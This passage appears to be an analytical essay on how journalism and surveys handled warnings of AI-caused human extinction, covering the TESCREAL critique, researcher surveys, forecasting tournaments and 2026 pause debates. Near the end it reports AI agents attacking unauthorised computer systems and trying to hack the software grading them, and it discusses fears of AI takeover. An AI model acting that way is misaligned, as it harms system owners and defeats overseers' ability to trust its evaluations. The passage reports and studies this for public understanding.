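Twelve days after the statement, Torres (2023) argued in Salon, in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, that some of its notable signatories did not mean by "extinction" what most people mean. According to Torres, they belonged to a group of overlapping movements that Torres and Timnit Gebru call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Torres's account, these movements share the hope that trillions of re-engineered or digital descendants of humanity will spread through space, nearly all of them living in computer simulations. Their followers need AGI to reach that future, but fear that a badly made AGI would destroy it.

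Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction means Homo sapiens dies out forever. Final extinction means it dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction means it dies out and leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. According to Torres, followers of these movements ultimately care only about final and normative extinction, and would see it as progress if conscious digital beings took our place.

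Torres offers some striking evidence for this. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully concluded that humanity had less than a century left and suggested ways to hasten its replacement by machines. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued speculatively in 2017 for engineering our extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources. Larry Page, a founder of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. But Torres does not say that any of the three signed the statement. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres also quotes, wrote only that human flourishing would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres concedes that such a change need not make Homo sapiens disappear and that not every signatory holds these views. Torres also concedes that the claim that nearly all believers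 expect humanity to become digital is a guess.

The disaster that the statement's backers had in mind also counts as extinction under all three definitions. Torres uses the standard example of an AGI that kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. Homo sapiens would be gone, so this is terminal extinction. The surviving machine would be a worthless successor, so it is also normative extinction. People who value the existing human species and people who hope for digital descendants both have every reason to prevent it. They would disagree only if AGI worked as its makers intended and those makers intended to replace us. Torres was right to raise that possibility, but it doesn't affect how likely an AGI is to escape control.

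Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the fear of rogue AI, as saying that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. This exposes a difficulty in defining existential risk as the loss of humanity's future prospects. By that definition, a healthy and peaceful world whose people stayed as they are might count as a catastrophe, which few people who read about the warnings in the news would have guessed.

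Torres had made much the same case for alarm ten months earlier. In 2022 Torres used the paperclip machine as a deliberately silly illustration of a serious danger, but in 2023 attributed it to others, as something that "TESCREALists argue". Torres had also made the case in *The Washington Post*, as Tangermann reported in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, a headline that presented a possibility as a likelihood. Salon's topic listing calls the 2022 essay "Will a super AI kill us all? Maybe", while the answer in the headline of Torres's *Will "godlike AI" kill us all* (2023), from that August, is "Probably not". Editors usually write headlines, so these are weak evidence that Torres had a change of mind.

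People can consistently fear a technology and distrust those who warn about it. Truthdig's later essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* does both, calling the public's worries about extinction "not irrational" and accusing Silicon Valley billionaires of deliberately muddling the discussion. But Torres's June 2023 essay doesn't mention that Torres had recently called for a mass movement against superintelligence, and Salon's readers would have judged the essay more accurately if they had known.

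Torres's essays have an advantage over Rozsa's interviews because readers can follow the reasoning step by step and see where it fails. But neither essay includes a reply from anyone Torres discusses. In 2022, Torres mentions the AI company 2AI, which dismissed fears of destructive machines as "crazy talk", only to disagree with it, and in 2023 quotes Ord and Bostrom only from their published work. Rozsa usually wrote to specialists and printed their replies. A reporter who had done that here could have asked Hendrycks which kind of extinction he meant, and asked Torres what had changed since the previous summer.

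## How expert opinion was really divided, and what has happened since

Replies from Hendrycks and Torres would have made the reporting fairer, but readers still wouldn't have known how many experts agreed with either of them. An article that quotes one believer and one doubter looks the same whether half the field shares the doubt or a tenth does. Surveys and forecasts can provide that information, although they have their own problems.

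### The survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed everyone it could find who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. It heard from 2,778 people, or 15% of those it contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the group offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that strong feelings about catastrophe would not determine who replied.

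Participants had to give a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is broader than extinction alone and close to the definition of existential risk. Each person saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
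| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Opinion also varied widely. On the first version, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points.

The second row is inconsistent with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so it cannot be likelier than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, which exaggerates the gap between the medians, and the means differ by only about three points. Wording had a larger effect elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but did not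 give the same chance that they could take over every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

Headlines in January 2024 reduced these survey results to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They left out that the figure also covered human disempowerment, and they made the median of a wide range of guesses sound like a finding about the world.

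The other answers show more about how the field was divided. About 68% of participants thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were likelier than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Newspapers had presented two camps, and many researchers belonged partly to both. Concern about extinction also did not mean support for a pause. About 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38% preferred faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. Of eleven worrying scenarios, the spread of false information, with deepfakes as the example, most often drew substantial or extreme concern, from about 86% of participants. Rozsa's April article had dealt with this danger.

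Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many reflected the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that a machine would one day be better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Others objected that AI Impacts had taken money from backers of effective altruism, one of the movements Torres had criticised. Margaret Mitchell, who also criticised the pause letter, ignored her invitation and suspected that other busy senior people would do the same.

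If many sceptics did what Dietterich did, the results would be too gloomy. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, around 15% of people looked at the questions and left without answering any. The *FAQ* also gives a separate result for participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to be campaigners. Their median was also 5%, which is good evidence against the charge that committed worriers produced the headline figure. It doesn't address Dietterich's other complaint, that few participants had done a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts "rough estimates". But the survey did refute the common claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

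### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers by having participants debate. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of specialists or superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

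They still disagreed at the end. In the results that Hadshar published with the institute, 29 AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and 88 superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The groups also disagreed about extinction from any cause. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the specialists put that chance at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%.

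Method probably explains part of the difference. A good forecaster starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjusts it. Humanity has never gone extinct, so starting there gives a low estimate. A specialist is more likely to start from how extinction could happen and ask what would stop it. Selection matters too, since people who already think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. On the other hand, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, often in politics, where there are many precedents.

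Their track records don't settle who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Even a clear difference in accuracy would have proved little about their forecasts for 2100, and if humanity did go extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts that had put the risk too low.

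The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Neither side moved far towards the other, so ignorance of the opposing arguments is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

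The survey's 5% and the tournament's 3% summarise what particular people believed when asked. They are not measured risks like an airline's accident rate, which comes from counting flights and crashes. The two figures also can't be compared with each other, because the survey's main question included disempowerment and had no deadline, while the tournament's concerned extinction by 2100.

Survey results can depend above all on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the AI Impacts question. The audience's median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Changes to the question and two years of progress in AI may account for some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an evening event about AI and extinction are hardly a representative sample.

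### Newer estimates

The institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. A journalist who quoted only the heads of AI companies in 2025 would therefore have given a misleading idea of expert opinion. But by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

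The panel's latest forecasts of disaster date from May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is far short of extinction. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The superforecasters gave higher odds than the experts, 70% against 62%, of a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, so their low odds of extinction did not mean they thought AI was harmless.

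*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found more disagreement about dangers such as misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), which have no historical base rates. Asking more people doesn't solve that problem, and neither does asking language models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models and warned that their answers probably echoed published polls. Journalists can likewise mistake each repetition of a famous percentage for new evidence.

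### Covering a danger that experts dispute

John Mecklin edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. His rule is to cover existential threats first and most strongly, because without a civilisation no other issue will matter. A week after the extinction statement, the introduction to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) with Mecklin suggested that AI had become an existential question simply because experts were debating whether it was one.

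That test is too weak, because experts can be found to debate almost anything. A newsroom that combined it with Mecklin's rule would let any sufficiently frightening hypothesis push out other news. Mecklin was more careful. He said the board that sets the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock had discussed scientists' significant differences over whether AGI would ever arrive, and he thought the warnings useful if they led governments to take the downsides seriously.

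The opposite worry is that such coverage is free advertising. Critics described in the same article said that industry leaders exaggerated the threat to sound both all-powerful and responsible. Emily Bender compared them to people shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft and wasted energy. The interviewer asked Mecklin whether AI developers who raised the alarm were so different from the *Bulletin*'s founders. At least one difference is that the founders weren't selling the weapons they warned about. But a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and many of the researchers who gave AI Impacts a figure of 5% or more had nothing to sell. A reporter can address both worries by stating the speaker's financial interest and comparing the claim with a survey, including the wording of the question and the spread of the answers.

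Salon took the critics' side in June 2026 with *AI doomerism is misplaced*, an interview with the writer Cory Doctorow. The interviewer, who had just spoken to Mecklin, raised the idea of an international treaty or a moratorium. Doctorow wanted neither a moratorium nor special rules for AI. He said that if an army bombs a hospital on a computer's advice, the people responsible should be tried for war crimes. He argued that the problem with nuclear war was the weapons, since an automated system could mistake a flock of birds for missiles and launch a strike without any intelligent machine being involved.

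Doctorow's point about responsibility is sound as long as people are giving the orders, but it is less useful for thinking about loss of control, where nobody gave the order. He also described military AI as something to use "if you don't care if the job is done well". AI's incompetence is one reason to doubt that it could overpower anyone, but that reason was weakening that summer.

### What events have added

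The six-month pause did not happen in 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. This is a fair objection to the timing, though laboratories could have used the six months to write the shared safety rules the letter asked for.

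Amodei changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, as Torres had predicted in 2022. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

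This supports Krueger's side on the point LeCun had disputed most confidently. The agents needed no human resentment or ambition to do harm in pursuit of a score. Amodei says that some even sacrificed themselves for the group's success, which fits the argument that a machine would value survival only as a means to its goal. But the incident also gives LeCun some support, because engineers found a failure while it was still small enough to study. It is not evidence that such a swarm could kill everyone. Amodei himself feared that one might take over much of the internet in the following 6 to 12 months.

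The extinction debate returned to the front pages that same month. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Some people called these warnings marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, but telling investors that the firm could not control its future product would seem more likely to put them off. Still, Hubinger's estimate is one informed person's judgement, and it is much higher than the typical answer in the 2023 survey, which set no deadline.

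*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down within a day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. Like the signatures of 2023, these statements of support required little sacrifice. Anthropic then made a larger one. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that he still considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

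Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is slightly too low. Both claims can be true, because a company can lose its lead in six weeks while dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. The company's research continues during the delay, and its rivals don't stop.

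Lifland wants a real pause in AI research and development, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, has also called for a pause and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Both are asking for more than the pause letter, which covered only the largest training runs. By Lifland's reasoning, even full compliance with the letter in 2023 would probably have gained less than six months.
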